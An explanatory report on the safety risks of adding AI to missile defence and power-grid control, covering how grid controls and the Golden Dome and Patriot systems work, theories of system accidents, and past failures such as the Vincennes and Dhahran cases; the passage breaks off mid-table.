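# Safety risks of AI in missile defence and power-grid control

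## What do missile defences and power grids do automatically?

A missile defence is a network of sensors, computers and interceptor missiles that tries to destroy attacking missiles before they land. A power grid is the network of generators, high-voltage lines and substations that brings electricity to customers. Both rely on automation, meaning software or equipment that acts on its own, because some of their work has to happen faster than a person can do it. Most of that automation predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI) and follows rules written by engineers. Militaries and grid companies are now adding AI to it. The risk this brings depends partly on which jobs the older automation already does alone and which still need a person's approval.

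### A missile engagement, step by step

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the American system for stopping a small number of long-range missiles aimed at the United States, with interceptors in Alaska and California. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), a U.S. Army manual for the soldiers who run the system, divides a ballistic missile's flight into three phases. The boost phase, while the engines burn, usually lasts less than five minutes. The midcourse phase, while the missile coasts through space, lasts up to 30 minutes if the missile is intercontinental (the Missile Defense Agency, which develops these systems for the Pentagon, says 20). The terminal phase, back inside the atmosphere, takes one or two minutes.

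Satellites detect a missile launch by its heat. A ground station passes their data to the battle management system. This software combines sensor data, identifies threats, and proposes or orders the assignment of interceptors to targets. Radars on land and warships begin to track the missile, and the software predicts where it will land. If that point is in a defended area, the software puts the whole system on alert without waiting for the crew.

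Identification is harder because the warhead separates from its rocket and travels among debris and, possibly, decoys. *How It Works*, a video from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that lower-frequency radars can follow these objects but struggle to tell them apart. Higher-frequency radars give a much sharper picture once they are pointed at the right area. The software could launch an interceptor using the rougher data, but it may wait until it has identified the warhead.

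Long before any attack, planners enter the areas to defend, the thresholds for engaging and the number of interceptors to keep in reserve. The software uses these settings to calculate how many interceptors to assign to each incoming warhead. The crew checks the result and can change it. No interceptor launches until a senior official, the "weapons release authority", gives permission, which covers one threat at a time.

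The software then sends instructions to the radars, the communication stations and the interceptor. In space, the interceptor releases a "kill vehicle", which checks its position against the stars, receives updates from the ground and uses its own sensors to select the object it will ram. Other sensors then assess whether the collision destroyed the warhead. According to the Missile Defense Agency, the software will by then have planned further shots in case the warhead survives.

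The Army manual says that the fire control software "was designed to operate autonomously". Operators controlled it through a procedure called management by exception, in which the software carries out the plan unless they step in because the plan does not fit the attack.

### Grid control, from milliseconds to hours

Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generators have to produce it at almost the instant customers use it. The generators of a whole region turn in step, and in North America they produce current that alternates at 60 cycles per second. This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Automatic controls at a power station can therefore detect a regional imbalance by measuring the frequency locally, without receiving a message from anyone.

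The quickest devices are protection relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when their measurements go outside set limits. If a tree touches a line, the relay trips a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, adds that many relays reconnect the line after a preset delay, in case the fault has cleared, and disconnect it permanently if it has not.

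The sudden loss of a power station makes the grid's frequency fall. The remaining heavy spinning turbines slow the fall by giving up some of their stored energy. Within seconds their governors, which work much like cruise control in a car, raise each plant's output. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that writes North America's reliability standards, gives a typical setting in which a frequency error of 3 hertz would call for a generator's full output, so a dip of 0.03 hertz calls for about one per cent of it. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest.

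Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60. That is the job of automatic generation control, a central program that works over roughly one to ten minutes. For each area of the grid it computes an error and sends generators signals to raise or lower their output. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

error = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

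B is the area's agreed share in holding the frequency steady, in megawatts (MW) per tenth of a hertz, and is negative by convention. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, B is −50 and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second is −5, so the error is −10 − (−5) = −5. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high.

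Human operators get involved in grid control on the scale of minutes. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group, describes the controls that act in seconds as autonomous and the slower ones as often involving operators. Operators call up reserves and then replace those they have used, which can take hours. Much of the routine scheduling happens through markets. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, plans generation a day ahead and then sends generators a new output signal every five minutes. If supply still falls short, an area's operator can order utilities to black out customers in rotation, according to the US Department of Energy.

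### Why nobody can route power like data

Electricity takes every path open to it, unlike a message in a data network, which can be sent along a chosen path. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast and Ontario, explains that power flow divides among the connected lines in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is a line's total opposition to alternating current. Some devices can steer the flow, but the inquiry considered them too expensive for general use. Operators therefore control it indirectly, mainly by changing what the generators produce, but also by reducing demand or by opening and closing switches to change the network itself (topology control).

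Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW from a power station to a city, so each carries 80 MW. If lightning disables one, the other two immediately carry 120 MW each, their relays disconnect them, and the city loses power. Engineers call this a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one overloads or disconnects the next component.

The standard defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the sudden loss of any single major component. Here it would cap the flow at 200 MW, although the three lines together could carry 300 MW, because after one line failed the other two would each carry 100 MW, their limit. Losing a second line would then put all 200 MW on the last one. Under American rules, operators have at most 30 minutes after the first loss to make the system safe against the next, which in this case means cutting the flow to 100 MW,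 perhaps by starting a power station on the city's side. Real lines have a higher rating for emergencies, and if these three could each carry 120 MW for a while, the original 240 MW would have satisfied the rule.

If one of the three lines has half the impedance of the others, it takes half the flow, 120 MW, and the others take 60 MW each. The first line is then overloaded while the other two have 80 MW of spare capacity between them, but operators cannot directly move the excess onto them. Switching off the overloaded line would overload both of the others, which would then carry 120 MW each. Reducing generation to 200 MW works, because the lines then carry 100, 50 and 50 MW. Any AI method for redirecting power is subject to the same physics.

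### Written rules, learned behaviour and human approval

The governor, the relay and the error formula are fixed-rule automation, so an engineer can work out on paper what they will do for any input. The missile defence planner is far more complicated, but the Army also describes it in terms of thresholds and parameters that people set beforehand. All the evidence so far about how the two systems operate concerns automation of this kind.

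Machine learning is software whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written out as rules. For example, a model can forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from years of past demand. Its makers can measure how often it is right, but they may be unable to identify a rule that explains a particular forecast. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are also machine learning, but they learn from very broad data, so one model can summarise reports, write code or operate other software on instructions in ordinary language.

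Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI can handle variation that resembles its training data, but that cascading failures and crises often fall outside that data. They base this on earlier literature and report no experiment. The argument is still plausible for the grid, because large blackouts are rare and so provide few examples to learn from.

With a human in the loop, a system acts only after a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The missile engagement includes both arrangements. Someone must approve the use of weapons against each threat, but the software then proceeds under supervision, and no person approves the kill vehicle's choice of object. On the grid, relays and governors act with no person involved, automatic generation control runs while operators watch, and operators order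 many of the larger changes themselves. An assessment of human control therefore has to consider each action separately, rather than the system as a whole, and include how long the person has to respond.

### Two theories of how such systems fail

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties behind his theory. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly changes others, as with the three lines. In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine faster than anyone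 can understand them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

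Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but not his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, and overlooked the option of making a system simpler or less tightly coupled. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The N-1 rule similarly gives a grid slack by keeping some capacity unused. It is harder to see how a missile defence could get such slack, since the attacker chooses when to launch.

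Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the three, has built a different theory on this criticism. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she treats safety as a problem of control across a whole system, including its managers and regulators. A safe system stays within constraints, such as a limit on how much each power line carries. A controller, which can be a person or a program, keeps a model of the current state of the process, updates it from feedback and acts on it. If the model is wrong, the action can be dangerous even though no part has broken. Working parts can also combine badly. In the three-line example, the city lost power even though the last two relays did what their designers intended.

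Leveson makes a similar argument about software. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, but it does what its developers specified even in circumstances they failed to foresee. Operators have also moved from running the process to supervising the automation that runs it, which is harder to do well. Leveson expects AI in process control to make all of this worse, though this is a forecast about industrial plants. *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) extends both theories to military AI and argues that AI makes systems more tightly coupled and leaves less time for judgement. The article uses no data, so its claims are best treated as hypotheses to check against actual accidents.

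### What the two systems have in common, and what they do not

Missile defences and power grids are both enormous. The North American grid has more than 211,000 miles of line at 230 kilovolts and above. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* describes how the American missile defence connects satellites, ships and distant radars to a fire control centre in Colorado. Both kinds of system can go from normal operation to an emergency within seconds or minutes. The worst emergencies are rare, so operators have little direct experience of them.

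A missile defence faces an adversary who studies it and designs decoys to fool it. Hackers can attack a grid, but most of its daily trouble comes from weather and worn equipment, which do not adapt. More information is also public about grids than about missile defences. The grid operator PJM publishes prices for more than 1,000 points on its network every five minutes, and the American and Canadian governments published a detailed account of the 2003 blackout. The US Army has published the order of steps in an engagement but not the thresholds that govern them.

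Mistakes are also easier to undo on a grid than in missile defence. A relay can reconnect a line, and operators can restore power to customers, although in 2003 that took up to four days in some parts of the United States. Crews may be unable to stop an interceptor after launch. The Army's "cease fire" order lets interceptors already in flight continue, and the stronger "hold fire" order requires crews to stop them only "if technically possible".

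Finally, grid controls face real events far more often than missile defences do. A generator drops out somewhere in North America every day, so the automatic frequency controls regularly handle the event they were built for. Missile defence crews train and qualify on simulated attacks, which include only what their designers thought an enemy might do.

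## What would AI decide in a missile defence system?

Current missile defences already use rules to select targets, and some can fire without a person approving each shot. Plans to add AI go furthest in Golden Dome, the programme President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend the whole United States against missiles. Its director, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, wants AI to merge sensor data and match weapons to threats. He also wants operators to be able to automate the entire process.

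### What fielded systems decide by rule

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles, classifies each object on its radar by comparing its speed, altitude and path with stored criteria. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which a friendly aircraft identifies itself to the radar. The software then ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to order each launch, while in automatic mode the software launches interceptors unless the crew stops it.

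Aegis does a similar job for American and allied warships. Its crews enter if-then statements, which the US Navy calls doctrine. For example, a crew could set the ship to engage any object that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed, and does not identify itself as friendly. The captain decides when to activate the statements that permit automatic firing.

Iron Dome, which Israel uses against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land. If that is open ground, the system lets the rocket fall and saves the interceptor for one heading towards a town.

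As publicly described, all three systems follow fixed rules. Officers can read the rules before a battle and work out how the software will treat a given radar track, even if they cannot foresee every track that will appear.

### The jobs AI would take on

The hardest of these jobs is telling warheads from decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both follow the same path. The defence has to separate them by shape, temperature or how they tumble. Engineers can write rules for this, but an opponent who guesses the rules can build a decoy that they classify as a warhead. A machine-learning classifier would learn from labelled examples, and might find combinations of features that nobody had thought of.

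Guetlein told senators in his April 2026 *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* that adversaries are adding decoys and other penetration aids. Osborn's *Industry pursues AI for Golden Dome homeland defense* describes companies' commercial interest in algorithms that would check sensor data against a vast database to pick out the real targets. The database is the weak point because no country has many recordings of an enemy's actual warheads and decoys in flight. Much of the training data would have to come from the country's own tests, simulations and intelligence estimates, and the enemy can change its decoys afterwards. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

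Combining sensor data is a less obvious source of error. Software must decide whether a dot in a satellite image and an echo on a ship's radar are the same object. If it counts two missiles as one, nobody fires at the second, and if it counts one as two, the defence wastes an interceptor. Statistical formulas have handled this for decades, but Golden Dome would draw on a much wider mix of military, commercial and allied data. In August 2026, Guetlein named combining this data as the main use of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

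The data also arrive in different formats. The blog Space4Peace (2025), reposting an account of an industry event, quotes Biltgen, a speaker from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, as saying that AI models can now translate between data standards. That sounds like work for general-purpose models. A translation error, such as a wrong unit or timestamp, would affect every later step.

After identifying the threats, the software has to assign interceptors to them and recommend or order fire. AI already recommends weapons elsewhere in the American military. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from several sources, tracks targets and recommends available weapons to use against them. Maven is a general targeting system, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would handle ballistic missiles. It does show that the technical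 step from recommending fire to ordering it could be small, because the same software can produce the same plan in either case and the difference is whether the launch waits for someone's approval.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Deciding which interceptor to fire at which missile is a standard problem in mathematics, called weapon-target assignment. The software chooses the assignments x_ij that minimise this quantity:

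expected loss = Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

Here i labels the interceptors and j labels the incoming missiles. V_j is the damage that missile j would do if it got through, on a scale that planners choose. p_ij is the probability that interceptor i would destroy missile j. The software sets x_ij to 1 if it sends interceptor i at missile j and to 0 otherwise. It can send each interceptor at only one missile.

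The term (1 − p_ij)^x_ij is therefore the chance that interceptor i misses if it is sent at missile j, and 1 if it is not. Π_i multiplies these terms over all interceptors, which gives the chance that missile j survives every interceptor sent at it. Multiplying by V_j gives the expected damage from that missile, and Σ_j adds up the expected damage from all the missiles.

Suppose a defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting, and faces two missiles with values of 10 and 4. If it uses all three interceptors at once, it has four options:

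| Sent at the first missile (value 10) | Sent at the second missile (value 4) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

The best split is two and one. A person could work that out by hand, but 20 different interceptors and ten missiles allow 10^20 assignments, even if every interceptor has to be used. For large attacks, software usually looks for a good answer quickly without trying to prove it is the best. Machine learning is one way to find such answers.

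Now suppose the software misclassifies the first missile as a decoy. It sets that missile's value to 0 and sends all three interceptors at the second. It calculates an expected loss of 4 × 0.027, or about 0.1, but the real expected loss is about 10.1 because nothing is aimed at the more dangerous missile. The optimisation contains no error, and a crew that saw only its result would see an expected loss about a twentieth of the correct plan's 2.1.

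The opposite mistake, taking a decoy for a missile, does less damage here but is easier for an enemy to cause. If the attacker adds one decoy that the software takes for another missile worth 10, the best plan is to send one interceptor at each object. The expected loss from the two real missiles then doubles to 4.2.

One partial remedy is for the classifier to pass on a probability instead of a verdict. If it gives the first object a 10 per cent chance of being a warhead, the object's value becomes 1, and the best plan sends one interceptor at it. If the object is a warhead, the expected loss then falls from 10.1 to 3.36. Below a probability of 3.6 per cent, the best plan again sends no interceptors at it. The remedy therefore depends on the classifier giving intermediate probabilities when the evidence is unclear, and an enemy who disguises a warhead as a decoy is trying to make it give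 a probability near zero.

The hit probabilities can be misleading in the same way. The formula multiplies the miss probabilities, which is valid only if the misses are independent. If a manoeuvre that defeats one interceptor would also defeat the next, a second shot at the first missile does not raise the chance of stopping it, and the two-and-one split again has an expected loss of 4.2.

Investigators can trace such an error only if the system recorded its inputs. The Space Review argues that when a learned model does the allocating, logs rarely show which alternatives it scored or what it weighed. The article proposes storing the observed situation with the confidence assigned to it, the options with their scores, and the model version. In the example, the record of the observed situation would show investigators the false decoy label.

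### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Assistant Secretary of Defense Marc Berkowitz described the existing homeland system, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, as a single layer built to counter a small North Korean attack. Golden Dome would add further layers on the ground and in space. More layers give the defence more chances to shoot and can also let it use each interceptor more effectively. In the three-interceptor example, the defence could fire one at each missile, check the results and save the third for a survivor, choosing the more valuable missile if both survived. That would cut the expected loss from 2.1 to about 1.5, if there were time for a second shot.

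The Pentagon plans to build the system in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, would connect mostly existing weapons to defend against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order, but the Pentagon refused to brief the office on its design, so the two estimates may be for different systems.

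The command-and-control software comes first. Guetlein has called it a "glue layer" on top of the existing tactical command systems, as Defense Daily reported in *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026). A consortium of nine companies is guiding its development. The Army is building similar software on a smaller scale for Guam, where a battle manager is meant to make weapons from several services work as one system. American forces overseas could also use Golden Dome's software, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026).

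Officials disclosed the first two large tests of the software in August 2026. They dated only one, which took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The Pentagon's independent test office did not oversee the June test. A separate body leads the validation in coordination with that office, according to Albon's *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (2026).

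In November, deputy director Marcia Holmes said the software had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests have been hard to obtain. These accounts don't show how much of the tested software was machine learning or whether the tests included realistic decoys.

The space-based interceptors are much further from use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as the programme's most contentious element. They are satellites that would ram ballistic missiles, ideally in the boost phase. An interceptor can reach a missile that early only if its orbit brings it close enough at the right moment, so the country could need thousands of them, according to Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in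 orbit* (2026).

Twelve companies are building prototype interceptors in a four-round competition, under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. In August Guetlein announced the end of the first round, which covered designs and ground tests of components. He expected every company to advance but had not yet seen the results. Flight tests begin in 2027, and the Pentagon will decide on production only if the interceptors prove effective and affordable. The interceptors are therefore the least developed part of Golden Dome, as well as the part that would leave humans the least time to make decisions.

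A lack of funding may slow all of this. Guetlein warned in August that without a funding agreement for 2027 "there is no Golden Dome". Holmes was less worried in November because the programme had already committed its 2026 money to contracts.

### Official plans and sales pitches

In August Guetlein said that operators would be able to choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to choose more automation as a fight speeds up. On 14 September he similarly said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that operators can then automate more of the process if an attack speeds up (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). These statements describe a design and do not show that the automatic setting works.

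Other officials have described more modest steps. The Army intended to begin by defining what people do at each terminal in a fire control centre, before working out which data an automated version would need, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Holmes, quoted in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), said AI will sort large amounts of data and quickly present options to decision-makers.

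Contractors have been blunter about reducing the human role. Biltgen of Booz Allen called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that a "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, if engineers verified it properly. Booz Allen holds one of the interceptor prototype agreements, so these remarks are partly a sales pitch. Defense One (2025) quotes another speaker, Wald, on moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, which Wald thought could reduce the crew from a dozen to "two men in a can".

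The disagreement over whether to keep people involved is not simply between companies and officials. Holmes also expects autonomy to reduce staffing and therefore operating costs. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, thinks command and control must run without human input.

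Reducing the crew could also undermine Guetlein's adjustable automation. Two people probably could not do by hand what a dozen did before. If the Pentagon cuts crews because it expects software to do most of the work, the "none" setting may be useless in a serious attack.

### The case for automation

A saturation attack uses more missiles than the defenders can handle at once. If a person had to approve the response to each missile separately, at ten seconds each, 30 missiles would take five minutes. The boost phase would usually be over by then. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who criticise Golden Dome's plans for automation, accept that no human chain of command could deal with thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack.

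This argument is weaker for the 2028 version than for the 2035 one, because a state with few missiles is unlikely to saturate the defence. However, a surprise attack on Washington could leave little time to respond, even if it involved few missiles.

Software may also make more consistent decisions. It applies the same criteria to the thirtieth missile as to the first, while a frightened or exhausted crew may not. It can also weigh factors that people neglect under pressure, such as cost. In the Red Sea, American warships defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much as their targets. Software that considered the price of each shot might have chosen cheaper weapons when they were available. But consistent software also repeats its mistakes. If it misclassifies one decoy, it will probably misclassify twenty more of the same design, whereas one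 of several officers might become suspicious.

### Who raises the level of automation?

Gopalaswamy and Dant's main objection is that Guetlein has described "a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then handles alone, and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens if a track could be a launch or debris, or if an adversary has learned what makes the Americans raise the setting.

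Both writers support Golden Dome and want it built quickly. Dant also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Target Indication from Space* introduces him as a vice president at KBR, a contractor whose subsidiary makes a laser weapon that the article uses as an example. The article also recommends that the government pay a neutral contractor to integrate the decision software. The questions are still reasonable, but these interests are a reason to look harder at the claim that the government "has not yet bought the decision". Nine companies were already working on the command software, and the military had tested its links between sensors and weapons. Officials have not published a rule for handing authority to that software, though a classified one may exist.

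The article supports its case with three episodes, all involving drones and none involving AI. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three American soldiers. The third is the Red Sea campaign. Detection was not the main problem in any of them, so better sensors alone would not have been enough. The episodes are less useful as evidence about AI. More automation might have helped with the choice of weapons in the Red Sea, but it would not have given anyone at Langley the authority to act.

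Guetlein said in August that "the warfighter" would select the slider's level, which could mean a junior operator, the general in charge of defending North America, or the president. His statement also leaves open what evidence would justify a change and who could lower the level again.

Deciding when to give the software more control is hard because much of the evidence would come from the software itself. Suppose it mistakes a cloud of debris for 40 missiles. Operators would see a saturation attack, which is when they are supposed to hand over more control, so they would give the software more authority because of its own error. An independent check, such as a second type of sensor whose data does not pass through the same classifier, would make this less likely. An enemy could also try to cause the error with cheap decoys, either to make the defence waste interceptors or to push it into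 a mode whose behaviour the enemy had studied.

Older systems show what a more complete answer might look like. On an Aegis ship, the captain activates automatic firing, and doctrine statements define which objects qualify. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without human involvement because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a while, whereas a wrongly fired interceptor may be impossible to recall. Israel has also had far more practice with incoming rockets than the United States has had with missiles aimed at its cities.

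## How have automated air and missile defences failed?

Aegis and Patriot have both failed in combat, and official investigators have reconstructed four of the cases in detail. In three, the system shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and in the fourth it let a missile through. The four failures killed 321 people. Because both systems follow fixed rules, these cases are only indirect evidence about AI.

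### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship, which had the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, and flew towards the ship without answering radio warnings. The ship's commander, Captain Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide how to respond.

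The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concludes that the ship's sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers fired, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The fighter label came from IFF. Aircraft reply to IFF in several modes, and the airliner was using Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft share. One operator's console also registered a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The console accepted replies only from a chosen area (the range gate). The operator had set the gate over Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner unless moved by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the military reply may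 have come from a different aircraft. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. In the last half-minute before Rogers gave the order to fire, the sailor who relayed tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The investigators could not reconcile these reports with the recorded data.

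Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and judged that neither mistake was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had the same duty to defend his ship. There are reasons to doubt this. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted Crowe's initial public claims that the aircraft was diving and that it was outside its normal air corridor. Crowe also accepted that the reports of a descent might have reinforced the decision to fire, in which case a correct report of a climb could have weakened it.

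Two small changes might therefore have saved the airliner. The range gate could have followed the selected aircraft automatically, and the large screen in the control room could have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe recommended looking into such an indicator and that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays. Both changes would have added automation while leaving the decision to fire with the captain.

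### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traces the failure to a rounding error in the computer of the battery guarding the Dhahran air base.

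When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and processed only the radar echoes from a small area around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a missile. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software lost the missile and the battery did not fire.

The prediction used the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form. It is 0.000110011..., repeating for ever like a third in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting the number off after 23 binary places reproduces GAO's figures. The stored value is then 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is about 0.000000095 less than a tenth. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so:

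clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 s ≈ 0.3433 s

tracking error = speed × clock error ≈ 2,000 m/s × 0.3433 s ≈ 687 m

GAO gives the 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the error about 575 metres. Either was more than enough to lose the missile. GAO's figures for shorter periods show how steadily the error grew:

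| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. A 55-metre shift was 20 per cent of the gate's width, so the gate was about 275 metres across. After 100 hours, the gate's centre was two and a half gate widths from its correct position.

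The error was harmless under the conditions Patriot's designers expected. They built it to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. After four hours, the gate for a target at that speed would have been about 9 metres off. The Army then used Patriot against much faster targets and left it running for days. Fixed-rule software can therefore fail when conditions change, much as a trained model can.

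On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data that showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach the 50 per cent limit after 20 hours (8 × 50/20), but officials did not work this out. They assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for the shift to matter. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

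The crew could have prevented the failure by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. GAO's account mentions nothing on their screens that would have shown the gate had moved, so they had no reason to think the battery was searching in the wrong place. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the drift from their recordings.

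GAO confirmed the cause by examining the program's individual machine instructions, a method that would not explain a learned classifier's mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles, which they intercepted. The other two were friendly jets, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three airmen died. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

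The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to explain how its air defence units had reached the point where this could happen. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not reflect the test results. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

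The crew that shot down the Tornado therefore saw a missile on their display, had no reason to doubt it and had less than ten seconds to decide. An IFF reply could have stopped them, but *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) reports that later inquiries found the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. The crew also lacked equipment that might have prevented the mistake. Knowing about the classification problem would have given them reason to hesitate, but hesitating could have killed them if the object really had been an anti-radiation missile.

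The Army's next big software update was meant to fix many of these faults. The Army tested the update with a new command post, where a larger team would see more of the air picture before anyone fired. Hawley reports that friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent" in the test, partly because the crews' training had again fallen short. He says the reason for the command post was that having "two people inside a van" run engagements was "no longer viable". The two-person crew that Wald suggested for Golden Dome would return to that arrangement.

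### Rare missiles and common aircraft

The share of mistakes in 2003 looks shocking, but even a very accurate classifier can produce it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and American Patriots engaged only nine missiles. Let q be the chance that the software misidentifies a friendly sortie as a missile, and assume that it detects every real missile. Then:

share of alarms that are false = 41,000q ÷ (41,000q + 9)

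| Misidentification rate (q) | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
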